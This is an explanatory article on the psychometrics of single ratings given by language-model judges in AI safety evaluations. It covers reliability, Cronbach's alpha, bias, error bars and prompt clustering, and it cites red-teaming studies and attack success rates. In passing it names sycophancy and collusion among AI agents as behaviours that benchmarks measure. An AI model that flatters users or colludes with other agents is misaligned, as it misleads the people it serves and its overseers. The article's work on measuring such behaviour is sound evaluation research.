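# Reliability and validity of safety scores given once by a language-model judge

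## Model-graded safety scores, and what reliability and validity mean

In a model-graded safety evaluation, researchers put a set of questions or scenarios to a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and a second language model scores each answer for qualities such as harmfulness or dishonesty. People sometimes do the scoring instead, but they are slower and cost more. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. In 35 of those papers, a language model did at least some of the judging.

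Often a single judge reads the text once and gives it one score. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, has examined how far to trust scores for over a century, mostly for exams and questionnaires. It separates reliability, which concerns whether the scores would come out the same if someone repeated the measurement, from validity, which concerns whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. Not all of its standard tools work with a single rating. For example, Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability coefficient, needs at least two separately scored parts.

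### How the grading works

An evaluator writes or borrows a set of prompts, and the model under test, called the target model, responds to each one. A program then inserts the prompt, the response and a rubric (written instructions on what each score means) into a template and sends it to the judge. The judge returns text containing a rating, which the program extracts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* documents this step for Inspect, its evaluation software. Inspect's built-in scorers make one grading request per judge. If the reply contains no readable grade, the software doesn't repeat the request and leaves that response out of the averages. If nobody names a judge, the target model grades itself by default.

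Here is an invented case. A user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night, and wants to know what to slip into its food to shut it up for good. The target model declines and suggests talking to the neighbour. It adds that chocolate and the sweetener xylitol are poisonous to dogs, so the user should keep them away from the fence. The rubric is short:

- 1: declines, and gives nothing that would help someone do harm
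- 2: gives no help, but doesn't clearly decline
- 3: gives some help, incomplete or vague
- 4: gives help that would mostly work
- 5: gives complete, usable help

The judge gives a 3, presumably because of the chocolate. Another reader might well give a 1, since the model refused and most dog owners already know that chocolate is toxic to dogs, and the rubric doesn't determine which score is right.

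Real rubrics look much like this one. The judge instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also use a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for greater harm. They tell the judge not to lower a score because of a disclaimer, and not to raise it merely because the topic is alarming. The second rule would help a little in the dog example. The judge in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) also gives each response a whole number from 1 to 5. Both rubrics describe a 3 as engagement with "an evident lack of discernment", so they probably derive from the same earlier rubric. Such reuse is normal in this field. Wan and colleagues found that only 5 of the 76 papers they examined developed their own definition of harm.

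The last step combines the ratings into one result. Suppose the judge rates responses to 200 prompts and gives 120 of them a 1, 30 a 2, 20 a 3, 20 a 4 and 10 a 5. The evaluator can report the mean, which is 1.85, or pick a cutoff and report the share of responses that reach it, which red teamers call the attack success rate. That rate is 25% with a cutoff of 3 and 5% if only a 5 counts, so a percentage reported without its cutoff means little. Wan and colleagues found the same effect in real ratings, where one set of 1 to 5 judgments gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted.

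### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. Despite its name, the true score is only the average score the same object would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Suppose the judge grades the dog response again and again, giving it a 3 sixty percent of the time and a 2 the rest. Its true score is then 2.6, even though no single rating can be 2.6. The error in each rating is either +0.4 or −0.6, and over many ratings the errors average out to zero because T is defined as the average score.

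T is the mean score over repetitions, so it includes any systematic bias. If the judge always marks a point too high, T is also a point too high. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, warn against confusing the true score with "Platonic Truth" for this reason. Even if the dog response deserves a 1, its true score under this judge is still 2.6.

Reliability also depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition is universally right, and that the investigator has to choose one to suit the intended use of the scores. If repeating means asking the same judge again with the same rubric, that judge's sensitivity to chocolate is part of the true score, T. If it means giving the response to a different judge each time, T is an average over judges and the sensitivity counts as error. Two people can therefore report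 very different reliabilities for the same ratings without either making a mistake, and a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing what the investigator allowed to vary.

### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

When errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

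reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between scores are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. The 200 invented ratings have a variance of 1.53 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.24. If the error variance is 0.46, then var(T) is 1.53 − 0.46 = 1.07, and the reliability is 1.07 / 1.53, or 0.70.

The split into true score and error is an assumption, because we can compute only var(X) from the ratings. Revelle and Condon point out that a single test has no unique split into true score and error. The same is true of a single rating, since a 3 might be a true score of 2.6 with an error of 0.4, or a true score of 3.4 with an error of -0.4. Estimating the split requires more data or more assumptions.

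The standard error of measurement (SEM) puts the noise back into the units of the scale:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For the invented ratings, that is 1.24 × √0.30, or about 0.68. A rating typically misses its response's true score by about two thirds of a point, which is easily enough to push a response over a cutoff. This figure is an average across all 200 responses, and Lee and Harris note that the error usually differs between score levels. A judge would probably give flat refusals a 1 nearly every time, while its ratings of cases like the dog would vary.

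The SEM carries over from one set of responses to another better than reliability does. Reliability depends on how much the scored responses differ from one another as well as on how noisy the judge is, so it shouldn't be quoted as a property of the judge alone. If the same judge, with the same error variance of 0.46, scored a batch in which nearly every response was a refusal, and var(T) fell to 0.20, reliability would drop from 0.70 to 0.30 even though the judge hadn't got any worse. Lee and Harris describe reliability coefficients as sensitive to the group under test and the SEM as relatively insensitive to it.

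### What bias does to reliability

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable. Adding a constant to every score changes the mean but does not change any variance.

An uneven bias is worse because it can raise the reliability coefficient. Suppose, ignoring the ceiling at 5, that the judge consistently adds a point to long responses, that half of the responses are long, and that length is unrelated to harm. This bias adds 0.25 to the variance of the scores, all of it in var(T) because the bias repeats on every regrading. Reliability rises from 0.70 to (1.07 + 0.25) / (1.53 + 0.25), or 0.74, even though the scores now measure harm less accurately. Lee and Harris describe the same effect for biased estimates of test takers' proficiency, where the variance of the bias counts as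 true-score variance and raises the coefficient.

### Validity

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A test is therefore not simply valid or invalid, as everyday usage implies, and the same mean of 1.85 can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The claim that this judge gave mostly low scores on these 200 prompts needs almost no support, but the claim that this model is safe to release needs a great deal, most of which would have to come from outside the 200 ratings. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, frames validation in terms of what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

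A rubric can describe something other than what the score is meant to measure. The levels of HarmfulScore, the metric in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, describe how far a model goes along with a request that violates policy, which it can do without causing harm. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for fake news and answers with a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, adding that the story isn't true. The model did roughly what the user asked, but it is hard to see who gets hurt. A high score would fairly reflect the model's compliance, but it would be misleading if read as a measure of harm.

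Reliability limits validity in one sense. Revelle and Condon show that a score can't correlate with any outside criterion more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If the criterion is expert ratings of harm, judge scores with a reliability of 0.70 can correlate with those ratings at no more than 0.84, and scores with a reliability of 0.25 at no more than 0.50. Random noise in the scores doesn't correlate with the criterion, so it weakens any real relationship between the two.

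High reliability removes one reason to distrust a score, but it does not guarantee any minimum level of validity. A program that counted the words in each response and converted the count to a 1 to 5 score would give each response the same rating every time. Its reliability over regradings would be exactly 1, yet its scores could have zero correlation with harm.

### Responses or target models

Reliability is about how well scores distinguish between the things being measured, which psychometricians call the objects of measurement, so it matters what those objects are. In a school exam, they are the pupils. Model-graded scores have two possible objects of measurement, and people switch between them without noticing.

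Sometimes the object being measured is the individual response. A company might want to know which of yesterday's answers to send to a human reviewer, or whether to release a particular answer. Then var(T) is the variance of true scores across responses, as in all the calculations so far, and an SEM of 0.68 is a real problem.

Published evaluations more often measure the target model. Each model gets one score, usually its mean over all the prompts, and the differences that matter are between models. Averaging reduces random error. If the judge's errors are independent, an SEM of 0.68 on single ratings contributes only 0.68 / √200, or about 0.05, to the error in a mean of 200 ratings. A judge too noisy to trust on any one response can therefore be good enough for comparing models. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that, in a simulation with right-or-wrong answers, a single graded response had a reliability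 of about 0.09 as a measure of the model that produced it, yet benchmarks with a hundred questions rank models stably.

Models' mean scores can also be unreliable when the judge is consistent. Suppose each model gets its own random draw of 200 prompts, and ratings within each model again have an SD of 1.24. The standard error of each mean is then about 0.09. If the models' true means have an SD of 0.5, the reliability of the means is 0.97. If the models are about equally safe, and their true means have an SD of 0.05, the reliability is 0.25 and the ranking is mostly luck. Even a judge with no random error wouldn't make that ranking reliable, because most of the noise comes from which prompts each model happened to get.

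If a judge is one point too harsh on every response, averaging over 200 responses doesn't reduce that bias. The bias doesn't affect how models rank if the judge is equally harsh on all of them, but it distorts the ranking a lot if the judge is harsh mainly on one model's writing style.

### Where the error comes from

Five things could have been different in a typical evaluation, and each could have changed the score.

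- The choice of prompts. Any set is a sample from the many that somebody could have written, and another sample would rank the models somewhat differently. Small changes of format matter too, even when the target model runs on its most deterministic settings.
- The target model's own randomness. Most models pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday.
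- The judge's randomness. UK AISI warn that on default settings a judge's grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. Setting the temperature (the control for how much chance enters the choice of words) to zero reduces the disagreement and doesn't always remove it.
- The choice of judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators, four of them prompts for the same language model and the rest simpler tools, over identical responses from two target models. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the first model as the more vulnerable, and another rated the second.
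- The wording of the rubric. The judge prompts in their review range from a one-line request for a rating of harm from 1 to 5 to a rubric with many rules.

All five count as error if the object of measurement is the target model and the claim extends beyond this particular test. If the object is a response, only the judge and its rubric can add error, because the choice of prompts and the target's randomness cannot change a response that already exists.

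When an evaluation grades each response once, three things vary from one response to the next: the prompt, the randomness in the target model's output and the randomness in the judge's rating. One rating per prompt is not enough to separate their effects. The judge and the rubric stay the same throughout. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compares this to an exam, with the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test and the judge as the scorer. One judge with one set of instructions is then a fixed, hidden condition of every score, and its effect on the scores looks the same in the data as a property of the responses.

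## Why a single rating gives no Cronbach's alpha

Psychologists usually report a questionnaire's reliability as Cronbach's alpha. They can compute alpha from a single sitting because a questionnaire has many questions, each with its own score, and these scores add up to a total. Psychometricians call the separately scored parts items. They call alpha a coefficient of internal consistency because it depends on how much the items vary together across respondents.

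### The formula

For a total made up of K items,

α = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so the bracket is 0 and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total is larger, because it also includes twice the covariance of every pair of items, a measure of how far their scores rise and fall together. The factor K / (K − 1) scales the result so that items in perfect agreement give an alpha of 1. For yes/no items, the formula is called KR-20.

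When a judge gives each response one rating, there is only one item, so K is 1 and the total is the rating itself. The bracket is then 1 − 1 = 0 and the factor in front is 1/0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Rating more responses doesn't change this. The 200 invented ratings from the previous section have a variance of 1.53, and 20,000 ratings would estimate that variance very precisely but still give 0/0.

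Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, rewrite the coefficient as K² times the average covariance between two items, divided by the variance of the total, where K is the number of items. With only one item, there are no pairs and therefore no covariance to average.

### One variance and two unknowns

Single ratings give us var(X) but not its split into var(T) and var(E), so a different formula wouldn't help. The earlier reliability of 0.70 assumed an error variance of 0.46. The same 200 ratings are equally compatible with an error variance of 0 and a reliability of 1, or with an error variance of 1.53 and a reliability of 0.

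Revelle and Condon credit Charles Spearman with seeing in 1904 that a second measurement supplies the missing equation. Write the two measurements as X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T, they drop out of the covariance, leaving cov(X₁, X₂) = var(T). So if a second set of ratings of the same 200 responses had the same variance as the first, 1.53, and a covariance of 1.07 with it, the reliability would be 1.07 / 1.53, or 0.70, with no need to guess the error variance.

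This still requires assumptions. With two measurements, Revelle and Condon assume that both reflect T equally strongly and are equally noisy. With three, they can let the noise differ, and with four, they can also let some measurements reflect T more strongly than others. They quote the psychologist Truman Kelley, who wrote in 1942 that a reliability coefficient has "embodied in it a belief or point of view of the investigator".

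An exam provides the second measurement in a single sitting, since anyone can score the odd and even questions separately and compare the halves. But there are many ways to halve an exam. Revelle and Condon took a 16-question ability test, which splits into two sets of eight in 6,435 ways, and found reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.87 depending on the split. The average was 0.83, and so was alpha. Much of alpha's appeal is that investigators don't have to choose a split.

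A single rating can't be split into odd and even questions, so Cronbach's alpha needs a second measurement. This could come from another judge, a second scored question in the rubric, or the same judge grading the response again (for which people often report an intraclass correlation). In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a judge's scores for how far sellers coordinated fill a table of 500 rows and 10 columns, one column per repeat of the grading, and alpha is 0.995. This alpha reflects only differences between repeats, so it would be just as high if the judge misread coordination in the same way all ten times.

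### Which tables of ratings give an alpha

Calculating alpha requires a table with at least two rows, which are the objects of measurement, and at least two columns, which are the items.

If the objects are responses and each has one rating, the table has 200 rows and one column. K is then 1, so Cronbach's alpha is undefined.

If the object is a target model and the evaluator tested only one, the table has one row and 200 columns. Alpha can't be computed because it depends on how item scores vary across models, and there is only one model. Giving each prompt its own row returns the table to a single column. The ratings have a variance of 1.53, but that is variance between responses, and it doesn't measure how well the evaluation separates one model from another.

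If several target models answered the same prompts, the table has several rows and several columns, even though the judge graded each response only once. Here are invented ratings for four models on three prompts, twelve responses in all:

| Target model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
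| Variance | 2.92 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 15.00 |

The prompts now play the part of items. Their variances sum to 5.83, the variance of the total is 15, and

α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.83 / 15) = 0.92

It is therefore too sweeping to claim that no index of internal consistency can be computed when a judge scores each response once. The claim holds if the responses are the objects of measurement, and it holds if there is only one target model. With several models on shared prompts, each prompt is a repeat measurement of the model. (The prompts do have to be shared, or the columns don't line up.)

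Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built large tables like this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected one response per prompt from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and scored each response once, using the method its benchmark prescribes. For several of the benchmarks, that method is a language-model judge.

Alpha describes the total over all three prompts. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to other lengths. If one prompt has reliability r, then K similar prompts have reliability

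K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For a reliability of 0.92 with K = 3, the formula gives r = 0.79 for a single prompt. Ten similar prompts would reach 0.97. The formula also accounts for the simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab in which one graded response had a reliability of only 0.09. A hundred such responses reach 0.91. The prediction depends on the extra prompts resembling the old ones, so adding prompts that every model refuses won't raise reliability as predicted.

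Four models are far too few to estimate any of this well. Under the textbook assumptions (normally distributed scores and equally related items), the 95% confidence interval around the 0.92 runs from about 0.45 to 0.99. Some real studies are nearly this small. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of five tasks on how well language models' confidence matches their performance, reports an alpha of 0.56 across eight models. The same calculation gives an interval from below zero to about 0.90. This interval is probably still too narrow, because some of the models share training data, and the paper estimates that the eight come from about five separate training lineages.

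### The judge's errors inside the 0.92

The judge's errors enter different parts of the calculation depending on where they repeat, so the 0.92 is not the reliability of the judge.

Suppose that the judge adds a point to every response from models C and D because they write bluntly. Without this bias, C's ratings would have been 2, 3 and 2, and D's would have been 4, 3 and 3. The totals would have been 4, 7, 7 and 10, and alpha would have been 0.79. The bias raises alpha to 0.92 because it raises the same models' ratings on every prompt, just as a real difference in safety would. It also puts C one point per prompt above B, when the two should have tied.

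If the judge is instead too harsh on every model's response to prompt 2, that column's mean rises and alpha doesn't change. If it misreads one particular response, as it may have done with the chocolate in the dog example, the error counts as noise and usually lowers alpha, even if the judge would make the same mistake every time. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, with one graded response for each pair of model and prompt, an effect specific to one model on one prompt can't be separated from random noise. An alpha of 0.92 could come from a perfect judge scoring erratic models or an erratic judge scoring steady ones.

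Textbooks deal with the first kind of error by making it an assumption: alpha requires that the errors on different items be uncorrelated. Critics of alpha say that it overstates reliability when this fails. Sijtsma and Pfadt disagree. They count a shared bias as part of the true score, so alpha never exceeds the reliability of that test for that group under that procedure. (They mean the population value. An estimate from a small sample can overshoot.)

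I think the disagreement is mostly about what to call the bias, since neither side disputes that it pushes alpha up.

In a safety evaluation, the 0.92 gives reassurance that the same judge would rank these models the same way again. The 0.79 is needed to assess how well the scores separate models by harm, but it can't be calculated from the ratings.

Some shared errors wouldn't even recur if the models were scored again. Suppose the judge has no stylistic bias, but its provider updates it after it has scored A and B, and the new version grades a point more harshly. The table of ratings is identical and alpha is still 0.92, but the gap between B and C would disappear if the new version graded all four models.

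Alpha also can't measure the effect of anything that stayed fixed for the whole table, such as the wording of the prompts. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, reports that personality questionnaires often give alphas above 0.8 with these models, but reworded versions of the same questionnaires agree poorly.

### Unequal prompts and McDonald's omega

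Alpha equals reliability only if every item reflects the true score equally strongly. Factor analysts express this strength as a loading, λ, the number of points by which an item's score rises when the underlying trait rises by one standard deviation. McDonald's omega lets each item have its own loading:

ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of the items' noise variances)

For example, three prompts might each have a noise variance of 0.5. One sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones, with a loading of 1.5, and the other two barely do, with loadings of 0.5. The loadings sum to 2.5 and the noise variances to 1.5, so omega is 2.5² / (2.5² + 1.5), or 0.81. Alpha for the same prompts is 0.68.

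Real safety prompts are at least this uneven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each prompt's discrimination, which is the counterpart of a loading for pass/fail scores, and found that it varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Stanford AIMS Lab recommend omega for AI benchmarks for this reason. Sijtsma and Pfadt are less concerned about using alpha. They argue that no model fits real data exactly, and that a coefficient that errs slightly low gives some protection against overestimating reliability.

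The choice between alpha and omega matters for a handful of prompts with uneven loadings, but hardly at all for a benchmark with hundreds of prompts that all measure one thing. Repeating the above pattern of loadings ten times, to make 30 prompts, gives an omega of 0.98 and an alpha of 0.97. Omega also needs enough models to estimate the loadings. Estimating them from the four invented models gives prompt 1 a noise variance of −0.28, which is impossible.

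### A high alpha from several different traits

Alpha depends on the average covariance between items, and very different patterns can have the same average. Revelle and Condon describe a 12-item scale with an average correlation of 0.3, which gives an alpha of 0.84. All the items might correlate at 0.3, or the scale might consist of two unrelated sets of six, with correlations of 0.66 within each set and zero between them. Six prompts about weapons and six about privacy could produce the second pattern, and the total score would then combine two separate traits.

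They also give a real example in which ten personality questions, five on emotional stability and five on openness, have an alpha of 0.70, although the two halves correlate at only 0.07. A version of omega that counts only what all ten questions share is 0.17.

Long tests make this worse, because alpha rises with the number of items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, cites an example with three independent dimensions in which alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen. Safety benchmarks are much longer. With 398 prompts, an average correlation of 0.05 between prompts is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

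In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the same number of prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They had results for 81 models, with each response's score averaged from two judges and converted to pass or fail. To test whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which prompts, they fitted statistical models to part of the results and predicted the rest. The prediction error (log loss) was 0.470 with one dimension and 0.287 with two. A more flexible one-dimensional model reduced the error to 0.322, but a model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced it to 0.258. The HarmBench total evidently mixes several traits, which a high alpha would not have revealed.

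Combining benchmarks can fail more obviously when their scores are negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was around −0.7). Adding the two standardised scores would give an alpha of about −4.7, which can't be a reliability and means that the scores mostly cancel out.

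Items can also move together because of how respondents answer, regardless of content. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of language models' values, reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 and takes them as a sign that the items for each value measure the same thing. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, because a model that tends to agree with everything will look consistent on a questionnaire where agreement always moves the score in the same direction. The models' apparent consistency fell as questionnaire design better separated such habits from the trait (r = −0.95), while the decline in humans was modest (r = −0.41). A judge that consistently marks down some models for their style would likewise make a table of safety ratings look more consistent.

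### Cut-offs and the spread of the models

*Value Portrait* repeats the usual rules of thumb that an alpha above 0.70 is acceptable and one above 0.90 is excellent. The dementia review says that an alpha above 0.90 should raise suspicion, because it often means that the items are near-copies. The invented alpha of 0.92 is therefore excellent by the rules of thumb but suspicious by the review's standard. Revelle and Condon call the standard for an adequate alpha arbitrary, and no calculation shows that 0.70 is acceptable but 0.69 is unusable.

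A deeper problem with a fixed cut-off is that reliability falls when the objects measured are more alike, as it did for the batch of refusals in the previous section. Psychometricians call this range restriction. With an error variance of 0.25, reliability is 1.0 / 1.25, or 0.80, for a group of models whose true scores have a variance of 1.0, but 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50, for a group whose true scores have a variance of 0.25. An equally noisy measurement therefore passes the 0.7 rule with the first group and fails it with the second.

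Dropping models A and D from the invented table likewise lowers alpha from 0.92 to 0.67, even though the ratings of B and C stay the same. Conversely, an evaluator could raise alpha by adding a model with its safety training removed, but this would not help distinguish the leading models from one another.

Safety benchmarks are prone to range restriction because many models now pass nearly every item, and scores that vary so little can give a low alpha even when the judge makes no errors. Stewart and colleagues planned to analyse four datasets from HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks, but excluded three because their average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94.

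A narrower spread doesn't always lower alpha, because the noise may shrink too. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), language models filled in questionnaires about computers and mobile devices in place of people. Their answers had about half the variance of the human ones and were rarely at the bottom of the scale. Alpha stayed near 0.94, within 0.02 of the human figure, because the item variances and the total variance had shrunk by similar proportions. Alpha could likewise stay high for a judge that never used the top of a harm scale.

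*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that the figure depends partly on how much the scored samples differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 with the judge's error rate held fixed.

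## What single scores already in hand can support

Regrading is sometimes impossible, for example when the provider has withdrawn the judge or the evaluator has only a published file of scores. The evaluator can still use the existing scores to calculate an error bar on the mean and, with one more measure of the same responses, can roughly estimate how reliable the single ratings are.

### The error bar on a mean

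Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that someone could have written. If they are independent of one another, the standard error of the mean rating is

SE = SD / √n

where n is the number of prompts. With an SD of 1.2 over 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.2 / 20 = 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 0.12, either side of the mean.

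This interval needs no extra allowance for the judge's random noise, because the noise is already included in the SD of 1.2. Miller splits each score into the average that its prompt would get over many repetitions and a random remainder, and the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the observed scores. Removing the noise would also narrow the interval only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.7.

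The interval does not account for bias. If the judge rates every response 0.3 too high, the interval is just as wide, but its centre is five standard errors too high.

With yes/no scores, even random mistakes shift the average, because a judge can only score a harmless response too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with error rates of 30% on one class of responses and 10% on the other. Suppose that such a judge flags 30% of harmless responses and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 5% of the responses are harmful, it will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.3 × 95%, or 33%, of all responses. If more than 75% are harmful, it will flag too few. Correcting for this bias requires the judge's error rates, which usually come from human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the judge's error rates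 on one model to correct another model's score. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the corrected comparison can put them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

The formula also fails in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated right-or-wrong scores and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every score is the same, as when a model passes 20 prompts out of 20, the SD is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the pass rate is known exactly. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. With no failures on 20 prompts, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0 to 16%.

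Safety tests often find no harmful outputs, but such a result only puts an upper limit on the harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that finding no harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that produced harmful output once in a thousand prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Both calculations cover only harm that the judge would catch.

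For two models that answered the same prompts, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each prompt. Suppose both models have an SD of 1.2 over 400 prompts and their means differ by 0.15. Treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated gives an interval of 0.17 either side of the difference, which includes zero. If the ratings correlate at 0.5 across prompts, because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both models, the paired interval is 0.12 either side and excludes zero.

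Ranking models involves many pairwise comparisons, and some gaps will look real by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that computes paired confidence intervals from a finished table of scores and corrects for the number of comparisons. When nine models were ranked by their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

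### Prompts that come in families

Safety prompts are often not independent. Someone writes a few dozen templates and a program fills in the details, or a language model paraphrases each request ten times. If a target model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated prompts.

Kaur gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

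design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. If the 400 prompts consist of ten versions of each of 40 templates, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 400 prompts then give about as much precision as 210 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±0.12 to ±0.16.

An evaluator who knows which prompts belong together doesn't have to guess ρ. Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect of the grouping from the scores themselves, by adding up how much scores in the same family deviate together from the overall mean. It was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

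A simpler fix is to average the scores within each family and treat the averages as the data. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cultural blind spots in safety checks on image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts that paraphrase only 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging within 1,410 clusters lowered its main result from 0.82 to 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86. That effect was large enough to survive the averaging, but a gap of 0.1 might well not have been.

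Responses to the same prompt also form a family. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a judge score 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The responses came from only 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the 8,830 responses would be equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones.

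Sometimes the published figures don't allow any correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which would better reflect what users receive, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

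### Estimating reliability from a second measure

A reliability coefficient is unnecessary for a mean, but it is necessary for a decision about one response or for any correlation between the ratings and another variable. Psychologists have worked on this problem for single-question questionnaires, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your job?"

Their usual method starts from the correction for attenuation, which *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* traces to Spearman's work of 1904. Random error weakens correlations, and the formula undoes the weakening:

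true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared language models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their behaviour. For verbosity, the observed correlation was 0.40. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71.

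Wanous and Reichers turned the formula round in *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure* (1996). If the second measure's reliability is known, the unknown reliability of the single rating is

reliability of the single rating = r² / (reliability of the second measure × true correlation²)

where r is the observed correlation between the two. Suppose that r is 0.70 and the second measure has a reliability of 0.80. If both measure exactly the same thing, the true correlation is 1 and the single rating has a reliability of 0.49 / 0.80, or 0.61. This is a minimum, because a lower true correlation makes the estimate larger. At 0.9 it is 0.76, and anything below 0.78 would give an impossible reliability above 1.

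The method still needs a second score, perhaps from human raters, for at least some of the same responses. That score must have a known reliability and measure nearly the same thing as the first. Keough's judge scored both truthfulness and sycophancy, and the two correlated at 0.40. If the truthfulness scores had a reliability of 0.80, the minimum reliability of the sycophancy scores would be 0.20, which is too low to be useful.

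### What the estimates look like

Wanous and Reichers compared single questions with longer scales for job satisfaction and for two measures of participation in decisions. The minimum reliability of the single questions averaged 0.57, and they considered 0.70 a realistic but conservative figure. Later work on job satisfaction pooled 17 studies with 7,682 people. Single questions correlated with the longer scales at 0.63 on average, or 0.67 after correction for the scales' unreliability. Squaring 0.67 gives a minimum reliability of 0.45, and more generous assumptions raise the estimate to 0.69.

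Other results were worse. Among 562 staff at two Canadian colleges, the estimate was 0.45 for overall job satisfaction and 0.21 for job dissatisfaction, though it reached 0.80 for a question about supervision. Loo (2002), in *A caveat on using single-item versus multiple-item scales*, tried the method on belief in a just world and concluded that single questions are defensible for homogeneous traits but not for relatively complex ones.

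Estimates of a single score's reliability depend on the method as well as the question. For ratings of college teaching, Wanous and Hudy (2001), in *Single-Item Reliability*, got 0.64 from the correction for attenuation and 0.88 from factor analysis. Their estimates were also higher for the average rating of a class (0.82) than for one student's rating (0.70), much as a model's mean score can be more reliable than the rating of one response. Zhang (2020), in *The reliability of single-item assessments*, tested several methods on simulated data with known reliabilities. The true values ranged from 0.28 to 0.59, and the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.70. Zhang recommends using three methods together to get a range.

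None of these figures applies to a language-model judge, but they suggest that 0.70 is an optimistic default for a single rating of something complicated.

### Errors that two judges share

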